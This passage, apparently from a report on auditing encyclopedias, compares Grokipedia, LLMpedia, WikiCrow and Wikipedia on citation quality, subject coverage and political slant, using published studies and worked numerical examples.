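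Not all of the unfamiliar sources are terrible. Triedman and Mantzarlis looked at 1,071 domains that Lin and colleagues had scored and that Grokipedia cited but Wikipedia cited at most once. The domains' average score was 0.48, near the middle of the scale. They included the Indian right-wing magazine *Swarajya*, which Grokipedia cited 6,369 times, and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which it cited 2,903 times. Grokipedia cited both far more often than InfoWars.

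### Why Grokipedia has both more citations and fewer

Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia had almost twice as many citations as Wikipedia. Yasseri and Mohammadi's study, later published in a journal as *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, found 20.8 references per 1,000 words on Grokipedia and 35.0 on Wikipedia. Both results can be right, because the first compares the number of citations and the second compares citations relative to length.

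The most obvious difference is that Triedman and Mantzarlis counted citations, while Yasseri and Mohammadi divided the count by article length. Suppose Wikipedia has 600 words on a small town, with 21 references, and Grokipedia has 2,400 words, with 50. Grokipedia has more than twice as many references, but only 20.8 per 1,000 words, compared with Wikipedia's 35. At those densities, a Grokipedia article will have more references in total if it is more than 1.7 times as long as Wikipedia's.

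The samples also differ. Triedman and Mantzarlis used nearly every Grokipedia article, and many of the matching Wikipedia articles are short. Yasseri and Mohammadi used the most-edited Wikipedia articles, to which volunteers have already added many references. Grokipedia's articles in that sample were only 22% longer on average, which isn't enough to make up for their lower citation density. In a similar sample, Mehdizadeh and colleagues counted an average of 257.5 citations per article on Grokipedia and 336.7 on Wikipedia. So for heavily edited subjects, Grokipedia has fewer citations both per article and relative to length.

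Averaging by article can also change the result, as it did for LLMpedia's precision. If one article has 100 references in 500 words and another has 190 in 9,500, their densities average 110 per 1,000 words, but together they have only 29 per 1,000. Yasseri and Mohammadi averaged by article, and Wikipedia's densities varied widely in their study (mean 35.0, standard deviation 37.1), so a few extreme articles may have raised the mean. Those articles can't account for the whole gap between Wikipedia and Grokipedia. In Mehdizadeh and colleagues' sample, Wikipedia had 34.0 citations per 1,000 words when averaged by article and 33.0 when pooled, while Grokipedia had 21.8 either way.

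Mehdizadeh and colleagues also found that Grokipedia articles have about 21 more citations for every additional 1,000 words, with much less variation between articles than on Wikipedia. They say this would fit a mechanical quota, though they can't tell whether there is one. If there is, the number of footnotes mainly reflects an article's length, and a long reference list isn't a sign of careful research.

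### What kinds of authority each site cites

A reliable source can be a historian's book, a government census or a newspaper report, and these are different grounds for believing something. *Epistemic Substitution* sorts nearly 600,000 citations from 1,000 pairs of much-revised articles into eight kinds of source:

| Kind of source | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| News and journalism | 43.5% | 30.9% |
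| Academic and scholarly | 26.7% | 9.9% |
| Government and official | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| Corporate and commercial | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| Reference works | 7.0% | 13.4% |
| Charities, advocacy groups and think tanks | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Opinion and advocacy | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| User-generated content | 1.4% | 6.6% |

The most striking difference is in the share of academic sources, which was lower on Grokipedia in all four broad subject areas. In the average article on history and society, it was 14% on Grokipedia and 36% on Wikipedia. Articles on the Holocaust and the American Revolutionary War were among the pairs whose sources differed most, while those on Switzerland and the iPod had nearly the same mix.

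Triedman and Mantzarlis seem to have found the opposite. Among each site's 100 most-cited domains, they counted 19 academic ones for Grokipedia and only two for Wikipedia. But these domains supply only about 30% of Wikipedia's citations and 25% of Grokipedia's, and a domain doesn't always show what kind of source an article is citing. About 10% of the Wikipedia citations in *Epistemic Substitution* link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, which a count of domains would put under Google or the archive. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the book itself, usually as academic, and included books with no link. They likewise classified a CNN report on YouTube as news and an opinion column in *The New York Times* as opinion.

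A language model, Gemini Flash 3.6, sorted the citations, and a second model agreed with it on 81.8% of a test sample of 400. Two people then checked 150 citations on which the models agreed and 50 on which they didn't. The two people agreed with each other on 90% of the first group but only 30% of the second, so some citations are hard even for people to classify. Sorting mistakes could easily confuse news with opinion, but they are unlikely to account for the whole gap between the academic shares of 27% and 10%.

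Mehdizadeh and colleagues say their categories do not rank quality. Apple's own specifications are probably a better source than a journal article for the storage capacity of an iPod. A historian's book is usually a stronger source than an advocacy group's page for the causes of a war, but it is harder to check. An encyclopedia that cites mostly open web pages may do better on reachability because its sources are less scholarly, so an auditor should score reachability and scholarship separately.

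### Citation recall and citation precision

To measure support, an auditor goes through an article sentence by sentence and compares each sentence with the sources it cites. Two scores summarize the results:

- citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations / sentences that need support
- citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

This precision differs from precision in the claim audits, where it meant the share of settled claims that the evidence confirmed. Some sentences need no citation. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) gives "Humans can walk but cannot fly" as an example.

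*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) has a rule for citations that support only part of a sentence. They count towards precision if the sentence's sources together support all of it and no single source does so alone. Here is an invented article about a botanist:

| Sentence | What the cited sources contain | Sentence supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
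| She was born in Hull in 1832. | A parish register has both facts. | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| She collected mosses in Norway and Iceland. | A letter mentions Norway, and a diary mentions Iceland. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| She published a guide to mosses in 1868. | A review confirms it. A town history doesn't mention her. | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| She won a prize for her drawings. | A newspaper mentions the drawings but no prize. | No | 0 of 1 |
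| She died in 1890. | There is no citation. | No | None |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67%.

An auditor needs both scores because each is easy to raise by itself. Citing every page on the web after every sentence would give high recall but very low precision. Deleting all the doubtful citations would raise precision but could leave readers with nothing to check. Grokipedia's article about Monday came close to that, because it dropped all 22 of Wikipedia's references and said only that the text came from Wikipedia. The text was a 96% match for Wikipedia's, according to a plagiarism checker that Tuquero used. The article's citation recall was zero, and its precision would be undefined because there were no citations to count.

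The definitions vary, and this changes the score. Suppose the town history had mentioned the botanist's guide but not its date. The town history still wouldn't count under the rule above, because the review already supports the whole sentence. It would count under the rule that human raters followed in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), and precision would rise to 83%. The more generous rule seems better for an encyclopedia, since a second source often helps a reader who can't access the first.

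Scoring whole sentences also penalizes long ones. If a sentence makes four claims and the source contains only three, the whole sentence fails. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) points out that this rewards choppy writing with one claim per sentence. It scores each claim against the cited source instead, so the sentence would earn three-quarters of the credit.

### How often Wikipedia's citations fail

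In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check claims from 1,485 English Wikipedia biographies against their cited sources. They found that the sources did not support 26.5% of the claims in the body of the articles.

That doesn't mean a quarter of Wikipedia is false, or even that a quarter lacks a good source. The researchers could check only sources that were free to read online, so if a sentence cited both a web page and a printed book, the fact may have been in the book. Wikipedia's editors also sometimes put one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it, which makes it hard to match sources to claims. On the other hand, the study left out sentences with no citation, and Walden and colleagues suspect that including them would lower the share of supported claims. People also disagree about whether a source supports a claim.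 When pairs of the researchers judged 160 claims in a pilot, their agreement was only 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Wikipedia's editors often leave citations out of introductions because the body is supposed to cover the same facts in more detail, so a checker who scored citation recall on opening paragraphs alone would give Wikipedia a very low score. Walden and colleagues found that the body didn't support 19.3% of the claims in introductions, often dates and places of birth or death. More than 80% of the claims in introductions couldn't be traced through the body to a source the researchers could read, mostly because the relevant body sentences had no citations.

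In September 2025, over 550,000 English Wikipedia articles, roughly one in 13, had at least one "citation needed" tag, according to *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026). This count leaves out articles whose missing citations nobody has tagged.

### When a model writes from papers it has found

*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) provides a second measurement of Wikipedia. It compares Wikipedia with WikiCrow, a program the team built to search scientific papers and write Wikipedia-style articles about human genes. The team generated 240 articles on genes that Wikipedia already covered and drew 375 statements from the pairs of articles. Experts graded the statements without knowing which encyclopedia each came from, and WikiCrow did better.

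Sources supported 86.1% of the cited statements in WikiCrow and 71.2% of those in Wikipedia. WikiCrow left 3.5% of its statements uncited, and Wikipedia left 13.6%. Of the unsupported statements, 12 in WikiCrow and 26 in Wikipedia went beyond their sources or contradicted them. For another 10 in WikiCrow and 16 in Wikipedia, the fact was probably in a source the article cited elsewhere, or the citation was too broad, such as a link to a database's front page. The difference between 10 and 16 could be due to chance.

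The researchers were testing their own product, and gene articles are a narrow, technical part of Wikipedia. But the blinding was good, and the Wikipedia result is close to the one from biographies, where about 73% of claims had support. About a quarter of Wikipedia's cited statements will probably fail a strict check. WikiCrow also shows that a language model can write text that matches its citations well, at least when it works from scientific papers and its designers have made citation a priority.

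### When people paste in a chatbot's draft

Ordinary chatbots have done much worse. Wiki Education, the nonprofit that teaches students and others to edit Wikipedia, ran 3,078 new articles from its courses through the detector Pangram, which flagged 178 as AI-written. About half the staff then spent a month checking them. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reported in January 2026 that the staff had expected invented sources but found them in only 7% of the flagged articles. The rest cited real and relevant publications, but more than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, meaning that the cited source didn't contain the information attributed to it.

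The two-thirds figure is a share of articles, while the 26.5% for Wikipedia's biographies is a share of claims, so they can't be compared directly. If one bad citation were enough to fail an article, almost any article would fail. An article with 20 cited claims, each with a 26.5% chance of failing, has a more than 99% chance of at least one failure.

In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification. That failure rate is far higher than any measured for Wikipedia as a whole. Wiki Education didn't report the same check on articles that Pangram hadn't flagged, so we don't know how often the students' own writing would have failed.

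Checking that a source exists is easy to automate, but it would have caught very little of this. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) found the same pattern when AI agents answered biomedical research questions. Nearly all the papers they cited were real, but 37.4% of the 4,649 real citations fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% were to the wrong paper. That last figure depends on the judge, and was 10.6% when a different model judged the citations. These were unsolved research questions, which are presumably harder to source than the facts in a typical encyclopedia article.

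One explanation is that a model can cite a source that it didn't take the statement from. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an experiment by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that writes from retrieved passages and found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. The same paper describes an earlier study in which sources did not support about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search. That model is now old, and the rate is close to Wikipedia's, though the two rates were measured with different tests.

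Verifiability was still the main concern in mid-2026, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), although the share of student work that Pangram flagged had fallen to just above 10% since the staff began intervening. When Pangram flags a passage, the staff remove it from any live article and ask the student to quote the part of the source behind each claim. The text can return if the student does so. This procedure is sensible because it doesn't depend on whether the detector was right about who wrote the passage. A student who wrote it from the sources should be able to find the quotations.

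### What is known about Grokipedia's citations

Nobody seems to have done a large audit of whether Grokipedia's citations support its text. Triedman and Mantzarlis left the question to future research. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified a quarter of a million of its citations but did not check whether the sources supported the text, or systematically check that every source existed.

The remaining evidence comes from small checks such as PolitiFact's. Tuquero found that where Grokipedia's wording differed from Wikipedia's, the new material was unsupported by its citations, uncited, misleading or opinionated. In the article on the "culminating point", a military idea from Carl von Clausewitz, Grokipedia named the wrong chapter of his book but copied the rest of the text from Wikipedia. This is a smaller fault than the one in the Feist article, because a reader with the book could still find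 the passage. PolitiFact also had to withdraw its claim that Grokipedia was wrong to say physics is traditionally the first prize presented at the Nobel ceremony, because Grokipedia was right.

Tuquero published a handful of examples but no count of the citations that passed, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them. The examples also date from November 2025, before Grok rewrote much of the site. The published evidence doesn't show whether Grokipedia's citations are now about as good as WikiCrow's or nearly as bad as those in the student drafts.

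## Coverage: which subjects and facts are included

Checking an encyclopedia's claims and footnotes does not reveal what it omits. It may have no article on a cabinet minister, or it may have one that leaves out the scandal that ended her career.

### Two kinds of coverage

An auditor can measure the coverage of subjects or the coverage of facts within an article, in each case against a list:

- subject coverage = listed subjects with an article / all listed subjects
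- fact coverage = listed facts in the article / all listed facts

Article and word counts don't measure how many subjects and facts an encyclopedia covers. A publisher could double its number of biographies by splitting each one into "Life" and "Career" articles, without covering any new people. Grokipedia's 5,600-word article on Adair mentions his academic title four times, and Sanger noticed that repetition accounted for some of the length of his own entry. If an auditor lists ten facts that a reader should learn about a botanist, a 700-word article with eight of them has 80% coverage, and a 5,600-word article with seven has 70%.

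A matching title also doesn't show that a subject is properly covered. Grokipedia has an article on the baseball player Bill Adair, so a program that compared titles would count him as covered, even though the article falsely credits him with a Pulitzer Prize.

### Where the list comes from

A coverage score depends heavily on the list of subjects being checked. Almost any general encyclopedia would look complete against a list of Nobel laureates and empty against a list of parish councillors. A fair list has to come from outside both works being compared, because if the auditor takes it from Wikipedia, Wikipedia automatically scores 100% and its rival can at best tie.

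The Signpost (2009) describes an early study that used only data from Wikipedia. Researchers at PARC, a laboratory in Palo Alto, used the categories that volunteers attach to articles (Albert Einstein's had 26 in January 2008) to divide each article among 11 broad topics. This showed how much of Wikipedia was about religion, for example, but not whether a small share meant that Wikipedia lacked articles on religion or that there are fewer religious subjects to write about.

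In *An Analysis of Topical Coverage of Wikipedia*, Halavais and Lackaff (2008) compared the spread of Wikipedia's topics with that of published books and checked whether Wikipedia covered the subjects in three specialist encyclopedias. Coverage followed the volunteers' interests. The sciences were well covered, while coverage of law and medicine, where practitioners need a license, was particularly thin.

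The share of books published on each subject is a questionable standard for coverage, because publishers produce many law books for lawyers, and a general encyclopedia doesn't need the same proportion of law articles. Comparison with a specialist encyclopedia is better because it shows which particular subjects are missing, though it works only for fields that have one. *Comparison of Wikipedia and other encyclopedias for accuracy, breadth, and depth* (Rector, 2008) checked historical articles against Britannica and two specialist works, so that the standard didn't depend on one editor's choices. But it examined only nine Wikipedia articles, all of which had counterparts elsewhere.

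### How Grokipedia's first subjects were chosen

Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia launched with about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia, but that the matching Wikipedia articles had received about 69% of its page views in October 2025. Both figures use Wikipedia's own articles as the list. The second gives each article a weight according to its readership. Together they imply that an included article had about 16 times as many views as an omitted one:

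(69 / 12) / (31 / 88) ≈ 16

Hadad and colleagues estimated how several features of a Wikipedia page affected its chance of inclusion. With the other features held constant, a page in the least-viewed of four groups had a 0.5% chance, and a page in the most-viewed group had an 83% chance. Pages where volunteers had recently undone one another's edits were also more likely to be included, and the number of references mattered less. These results fit Musk's account, reported by PolitiFact, that Grok started from the top million Wikipedia articles.

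At launch, nearly every Grokipedia article had a Wikipedia page with the same title. Grokipedia could therefore offer more facts than Wikipedia but hardly any subjects that Wikipedia lacked, despite Musk's promise of greater breadth. Starting with popular subjects is still sensible, since it serves the most readers with the fewest articles.

Grok's rewriting followed a different pattern, concentrating on Wikipedia's best-rated articles and on biography, politics, society and history. Hadad and colleagues found that the most viewed pages were less likely to be rewritten than other pages with similar numbers of references and recent edits. An article copied unchanged covers the same facts as the original, so any large differences in fact coverage at launch should be in the rewritten articles.

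### From 885,000 articles to six million

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Grokipedia 'Is Growing' After Surging to 1.8M Articles* reports that Grokipedia had 1,795,736 articles on 30 December 2025. Dezső's *Elon Musk’s latest move* puts the total at more than six million by mid-January 2026. If both figures are right, Grokipedia added over four million articles in about two weeks. The total then barely changed, and in August DiResta and Robertson found 5.9 million pages in the site map.

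Grokipedia now has about 86% as many articles as Wikipedia (six million compared with seven million). Its coverage of Wikipedia's subjects could still be as low as about 12%, if none of the added articles has a counterpart in Wikipedia, or as high as 86%, if all of them do. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the added articles, which could cover the rest of Wikipedia's subjects, cover subjects that Wikipedia lacks, or be duplicates under other titles.

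DiResta and Robertson also found that millions of the minor pages had no recorded visits. An unread page may eventually be useful to someone, but no reader has yet had a chance to notice its mistakes.

### Looking for 6,846 politicians

Vlahos and colleagues studied political slant, but their sampling method comes close to a test of subject coverage. They started with WhoGov, a dataset of government members in 177 countries, and took the 9,752 people who had served between 2016 and 2023. They then excluded 2,906 people whose parties had no expert rating, a reason unrelated to either encyclopedia. This left 6,846 people.

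In March 2026, the researchers found articles in both Grokipedia and English Wikipedia for 1,836 of the 6,846 politicians, or 27%. Their search program could have missed some articles, so they searched by hand for 100 of the unmatched politicians and found suitable articles for only two. Even if the program had missed articles for 7% of the unmatched politicians, which is near the upper limit consistent with that sample, the share found in both works would rise only to 32%.

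The researchers later dropped 233 pairs because an article lacked the politician's year of birth or any political keywords. Some of those articles were probably about other people with the same name, which is an error in the other direction. The researchers also dropped 180 pairs for having too little text and 29 for incomplete party ratings, leaving 1,394 pairs in the study.

It is tempting to conclude that each encyclopedia lacks most of the world's ministers, but the figures don't establish that:

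| | In Grokipedia | Not in Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| In Wikipedia | 1,836 | Unknown |
| Not in Wikipedia | Unknown | Unknown |

The three unknown numbers add up to 5,010. Wikipedia might have an article on every politician and Grokipedia on only 1,836, or the other way round. Or each might cover 63% of the list, with little overlap between them. Counting the 5,010 separately for each encyclopedia and country would turn this by-product into a coverage audit with little extra work.

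The losses also limit what the study can show about slant, because its results describe only politicians prominent enough to have substantial articles in both works. Ministers from countries that English-language newspapers rarely mention probably make up a smaller share of the 1,394 than of the original 9,752.

An audit that compares only subjects included in both works can reveal missing facts but not missing articles, because each work covers every subject in the sample. Adding more article pairs doesn't fix this. Nature dropped the subjects that Britannica lacked, and the comparison of LLMpedia with Grokipedia used only subjects on which both had articles.

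### Subjects chosen by a language model

LLMpedia reverses the usual comparison by starting with subjects a model chose and checking whether Wikipedia covers them. Saeed and Razniewski audited a random sample of 1,000 articles and found that Wikipedia covered 56.7% of the subjects. Coverage fell with distance from the starting subject, Vannevar Bush, from 92% at two links to 67% at four and 51% at six.

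This apparently large gap in Wikipedia is measured against LLMpedia's own list of subjects, all of which LLMpedia covers. The same figures can be used to estimate how much of Wikipedia LLMpedia covers. If Wikipedia has 56.7% of about a million subjects, the two works share roughly 570,000, or about 8% of English Wikipedia's seven million articles. That is a maximum, since several LLMpedia subjects may lead to the same Wikipedia article.

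A different model would have produced a different list. Saeed and Razniewski compared about 120,000 subjects from each of three model families, all starting from Bush, and found only 20,417 in all three lists. They report the overlap as 7.3% of the roughly 280,000 different subjects across the three lists. The shared subjects make up 17% of each model's own list.

They attribute the small overlap to real differences in what the models know, but some of it probably comes from stopping at 120,000 articles. The gpt-5-mini run continued to a million articles and may have reached many of the other models' subjects later. The overlap reflects the subjects the models reached early, not all the subjects they could write about.

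Wikipedia had articles on 94% of a sample of the shared subjects, compared with 71% to 72% of samples from the models' separate lists. Agreement among models may therefore be a rough sign that a subject is well established. However, the models share much of their training text, including Wikipedia, so their agreement does not independently confirm that a subject exists.

### When an extra subject is a gain

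The auditing software found usable pages about only 311 of the 433 sampled subjects that Wikipedia lacked, counting just the websites that met its quality rules. If the sample is representative, neither Wikipedia nor those websites support around 120,000 of gpt-5-mini's million articles. Some of the subjects of these articles must be real people and places known mainly from printed books or from sources in other languages, but others may be invented.

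The 311 are more promising, though some of the pages may describe namesakes, and the judge could not confirm many of the articles' claims.

A subject's absence from Wikipedia can also be deliberate. Wikipedia's notability guideline generally requires significant coverage in independent, reliable sources before a subject gets its own article, and editors often cover minor subjects in articles on broader ones. A village school may have a paragraph in the article on the village. If an AI-written encyclopedia gives the school its own page with the same three facts, its article count rises without any added information.

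An auditor could count an extra subject as a gain only if an independent source confirms that it exists and the article contains supported facts that appear nowhere in the other encyclopedia. On the evidence so far, at most 31% of LLMpedia's subjects (311 of 1,000) would meet that test, and the real figure is probably well below that. The rule would tend to exclude subjects known only from oral tradition or local archives, but Wikipedia's rules already exclude many of those.

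LLMpedia also loses subjects. If a model refers to a place in Germany and a place in the United States simply as "Dresden", the software treats them as the same subject and writes one article.

### Women, regions and languages

Wikipedia's volunteers are mostly men. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* reviews surveys that corrected for earlier sampling problems, including one of a nationally representative sample of American adults. The surveys' estimates of the gender gap varied, but none overturned that conclusion. Other research connects the gap among editors to inequality in the articles.

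Women are the subjects of only about a fifth of English Wikipedia's biographies. That is a share, and it doesn't measure coverage, because past discrimination also left fewer women in the offices and professions that encyclopedias record. An outside list separates the two problems. Suppose a national academy's records name 800 men and 200 women. These two encyclopedias are invented:

| | Men included | Women included | Women's share of biographies |
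|---|---|---|---|
| First encyclopedia | 720 (90%) | 140 (70%) | 16% |
| Second encyclopedia | 400 (50%) | 100 (50%) | 20% |

The second has the more balanced proportions, but a reader looking for a particular woman is more likely to find her in the first.

There is a little evidence that models could narrow this gap. Saeed and Razniewski mention that GPTKB, a database of facts extracted from a language model, represents women more than Wikipedia does, and they attribute this to developers' work on reducing bias. They give no figures, and a database entry contains much less than a biography. Grokipedia's first articles could hardly have narrowed the gap in subjects, because a woman without a Wikipedia article had almost no chance of getting a Grokipedia article.

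Wikipedia also covers Western subjects better than those in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. In LLMpedia's runs on single topics, Wikipedia had articles on 83% of the subjects that the DeepSeek model generated about the US civil rights movement, but only 70% of those about Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia. Saeed and Razniewski interpret this difference as weaker coverage of the non-English-speaking world. The model may also have invented more subjects about Dutch colonization, or spelled more names in ways that the search didn't match.

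Choosing articles by page views tends to reproduce such a gap. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Canada and Australia) supplied 95% of the views of the Wikipedia articles that Grokipedia included. That figure measures where readers are, and many British readers look up subjects in Kenya or Peru. Still, someone well known in Mali but rarely looked up in English would have had little chance of being included. Vlahos and colleagues cite an argument that Wikipedia's biases come partly from its sources, whose writers often resemble its mostly Western, white and male editors. A model that relies on the same sources would inherit that problem even without human editors.

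The gap between languages is wider still. Adair gives Wikipedia's total as 68 million articles in more than 300 languages, though many of them cover the same subjects. More than 50 million people speak Gujarati, but the Gujarati edition had only 30,912 articles in September 2026, and it had grown by fewer than a thousand in four years. Galician has fewer than three million speakers and an edition of about 235,000 articles. Grokipedia is available only in English, so someone who reads only Gujarati would need a translation program to use its six million articles, and such a program would work on Wikipedia's English articles too.

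### Facts within an article

Matched pairs of articles are useful for comparing facts, and the AI-written version is sometimes better. In Wikipedia's article on the actress Ellen David, the career section was little more than one sentence listing her roles. Triedman and Mantzarlis preferred Grokipedia's version, which summarized her career in prose and put the roles in a table. (The paper's appendix seems to have swapped the two passages' headings.) The summary starts with her first roles in 1988 and separates her films from her television work. It also explains that she is best known for voicing characters in animated series such as *Arthur* and *Caillou*, which a reader could hardly have learned from a list of titles.

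The two versions name several of the same productions, so an auditor who counted only her credits could miss the improvement. The auditor would detect it with a checklist that also covered when her career began and what she is known for. The checklist should be based on a separate source, such as a film institute's biography, because one based on Grokipedia's article would favor Grokipedia.

The study that compared German Wikipedia's drug articles with two textbooks used this method. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of Grokipedia. An auditor would need a standard textbook and a sample of articles, and would have to choose the facts to check before opening either encyclopedia.

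## Slant: choice of facts, sources and wording

Checking an article against a list of facts misses differences in emphasis and wording. An article on a politician may mention both her reforms and her scandal but give the reforms six paragraphs and the scandal half a sentence, or call her supporters "activists" and her opponents "extremists". Such differences amount to slant when they consistently favor one side.

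Slant can influence readers even when every fact is right. Bayer and Mitchsavl summarize an experiment by Shu, Karell and colleagues, who gave people accounts of two historical strikes, written either by Wikipedia's editors or by the language model GPT-4o. The model's summaries were factually accurate, but people who read its default versions expressed more liberal opinions afterward than people who read Wikipedia's. Versions deliberately given a conservative framing mainly influenced readers who were already conservative.

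### One event in two sentences

In April 2019 Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law banning abortion after about the sixth week of pregnancy. Koch and Posztos compare how Wikipedia and Grokipedia report this. Wikipedia reports only that he signed the "Heartbeat Bill" and what it prohibits. Grokipedia's sentence includes the same facts, but it opens with "A longstanding pro-life advocate" and ends by explaining that a heartbeat is detectable "typically around six weeks of pregnancy".

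The opening phrase is a choice of wording, since opponents of abortion call themselves "pro-life" and a writer on the other side would probably put "anti-abortion". The mention of six weeks is a choice of fact, and one that critics of these laws often stress, because many women don't yet know at six weeks that they are pregnant. The two additions therefore arguably lean in opposite directions. Even so, the program that Koch and Posztos used to classify political text put the probability that the author supports conservatives at 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's, a difference far larger than most human readers would see.

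Comparing two works also can't reveal a slant they share. For example, both sentences use the bill's term, "fetal heartbeat", while Koch and Posztos refer to cardiac activity in an embryo, a description many doctors prefer.

Neither sentence contains an error. Either could cite a conservative newspaper without using conservative wording, so the leaning of an article's sources is separate from the slant of its wording. A favorable tone is also separate from political slant, since an encyclopedia could flatter every politician equally without taking sides. A single sentence can't establish a systematic tilt, so researchers have to count something across many articles, and what they choose to count limits what they can find.

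### Partisan phrases in Wikipedia and Britannica

American politicians often use different names for the same thing, such as "death tax" (Republicans) and "estate tax" (Democrats). Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, searched 3,918 pairs of Wikipedia and Britannica articles on US politics, all collected on 8 June 2012, for 1,000 phrases typical of one party or the other. Two economists had compiled the phrases from the record of Congress.

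Each article received a slant score, negative if its phrases were more typical of Democrats and positive if they were more typical of Republicans. Its bias score is the same number without the sign:

bias = |slant|

If one article scores −0.3 and another +0.3, their average slant is zero, but their average bias, which ignores direction, is 0.3. An encyclopedia could therefore be balanced on average even if every article is one-sided.

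| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Average slant | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Average bias | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Articles with at least one listed phrase | 73% | 34% |
| Average length in words | 4,113 | 1,778 |

Wikipedia and Britannica both leaned towards the Democrats, Wikipedia more so. Much of the difference comes from article length. An article with none of the phrases scores zero, so two-thirds of Britannica's articles counted as neutral, whatever else they contained. When Greenstein and Zhu allowed for length, the gap in bias fell from 0.074 to 0.023 and the gap in slant from 0.036 to 0.013.

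They also divided each article's score by its word count, and by that measure Wikipedia had only about half as much bias as Britannica. This reversal deserves little weight because the scores range from about −0.6 to 0.6 however long the article is, so dividing by length makes short articles look more biased. A 100-word article with a bias of 0.3 would get 50 times the per-word score of a 5,000-word article with the same bias.

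Articles that volunteers had revised more often were less biased. Among articles of the same length, doubling the number of revisions was associated with a bias about 0.01 lower. At that rate, an article with the average 1,924 revisions would need roughly 9,500 in total to close the remaining gap of 0.023, and few articles get that many. Revision may not be the cause of the lower bias. Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, an account of the pair's earlier research, reports that Wikipedia became more neutral mostly because newer articles were added, and that revision contributed only slightly.

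Some phrases on the list, such as "Saddam Hussein", have no partisan alternative, so an article might score as slanted merely because of its subject. To address this, Greenstein and Zhu had a copy editor look for substitutes. The editor found them for 638 of the phrases, and the results held when only those phrases were counted. But counting phrases still can't distinguish using a phrase from discussing it, so an article explaining why Republicans say "death tax" would score as Republican. It also misses slant by omission. An article that left out every argument against the tax would score as neutral if it used none of the listed phrases.

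### The leaning of the newspapers cited

In *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, published in May 2026, two researchers at Trinity College Dublin measured the political leaning of the news outlets that each encyclopedia cites. They first sorted 17,790 article pairs by how much the texts differed, using eight measures of vocabulary, shared phrases, meaning and style. The measures mostly rose and fell together, and a single similarity score accounted for 94% of their variation. The researchers calculated this score with principal components analysis, which finds the weighted combination of several measures that captures the most variation.

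The scores formed two clusters. In 6,089 pairs (34%) Grokipedia's text was very similar to Wikipedia's, and in the other 11,701 (66%) it was substantially different.

According to the preprint by Yasseri and Mohammadi, they scored outlets from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and averaged the scores in each article, counting an outlet once for every time the article linked to it. Then:

bias shift = Grokipedia's average − Wikipedia's average

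Suppose Wikipedia cites a left-leaning outlet, rated −0.5, six times and a right-leaning outlet, rated 0.5, twice. Its average is −0.25. If Grokipedia cites the same outlets five times and three times, its average is −0.125. Grokipedia's average is 0.125 further right than Wikipedia's, but its sources still lean left overall.

Grokipedia articles that were similar to their Wikipedia counterparts showed little change in slant. The dissimilar ones shifted to the right on average, though many individual articles shifted left. The news sources Grokipedia cited most in this group were still mostly left-leaning. The journal article plots the average shift but doesn't state its size in the text, so it is better evidence of the shift's direction than of its size.

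The strongest rightward shifts were in religion, history, and literature and art. Politics was not among them, even though it was one of the subjects where the two texts differed most. The preprint listed languages and business instead of literature and art, so the results for religion and history are more dependable.

An outlet's rating doesn't show what the cited report contains or why the article cites it. An article could quote a right-wing website to criticize it, and the score would still move right. The ratings also mainly cover widely shared news media. In the similar sample that Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified, news made up only 31% of Grokipedia's citations, so its other sources, such as books, government pages and advocacy groups, barely affect the score.

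### Six divisive subjects

Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?*, compared the two encyclopedias' articles on abortion, cannabis legalization, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration, which polls show deeply divide Americans. They scored every sentence from 0 (left) to 1 (right) with a classifier trained on about 360,000 newspaper articles.

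Most articles in both works averaged on the left half of the scale. Grokipedia was further right on all six subjects and reached about 0.6 on cannabis and gun control. On four of the subjects, its sentences also split more clearly into left-leaning and right-leaning groups. Such a split could mean that an article states both sides strongly, which an average would not show.

Eibl and colleagues then examined which sentences came first, because people read only about 18% of the words on a typical web page. They took the first 18% of each article and used a measure from research on search engines called nDCG. Each sentence of the chosen kind earns points according to its position *i*:

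points = 1 / log₂(*i* + 1)

The first position is worth 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.50 and the fourth 0.43. The score is the total divided by the highest total possible for that number of sentences. If two of four sentences lean right and come first, the score is 1. If they come last, it is (0.50 + 0.43) / (1 + 0.63), or 0.57.

The two works' scores differed by 0.07 on average for left-leaning sentences but by 0.28 for right-leaning ones, which Grokipedia tended to put nearer the top of its articles. The score depends on where sentences appear and not on how many there are, so an article whose only right-leaning sentence comes first would get a perfect score.

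The examples that Eibl and colleagues print give reason to doubt the finding that both works lean left. Grokipedia states that the Sandy Hook school shooting killed 20 children and six adults, and the classifier labeled that statement left-leaning. Nobody on the right disputes those numbers in good faith. Presumably the classifier had learned that left-leaning newspapers write more about shootings, and its left-to-right scale had no separate label for a plain fact. The comparison between the two works is sounder because both write about the same subject, but it is based on only six pairs.

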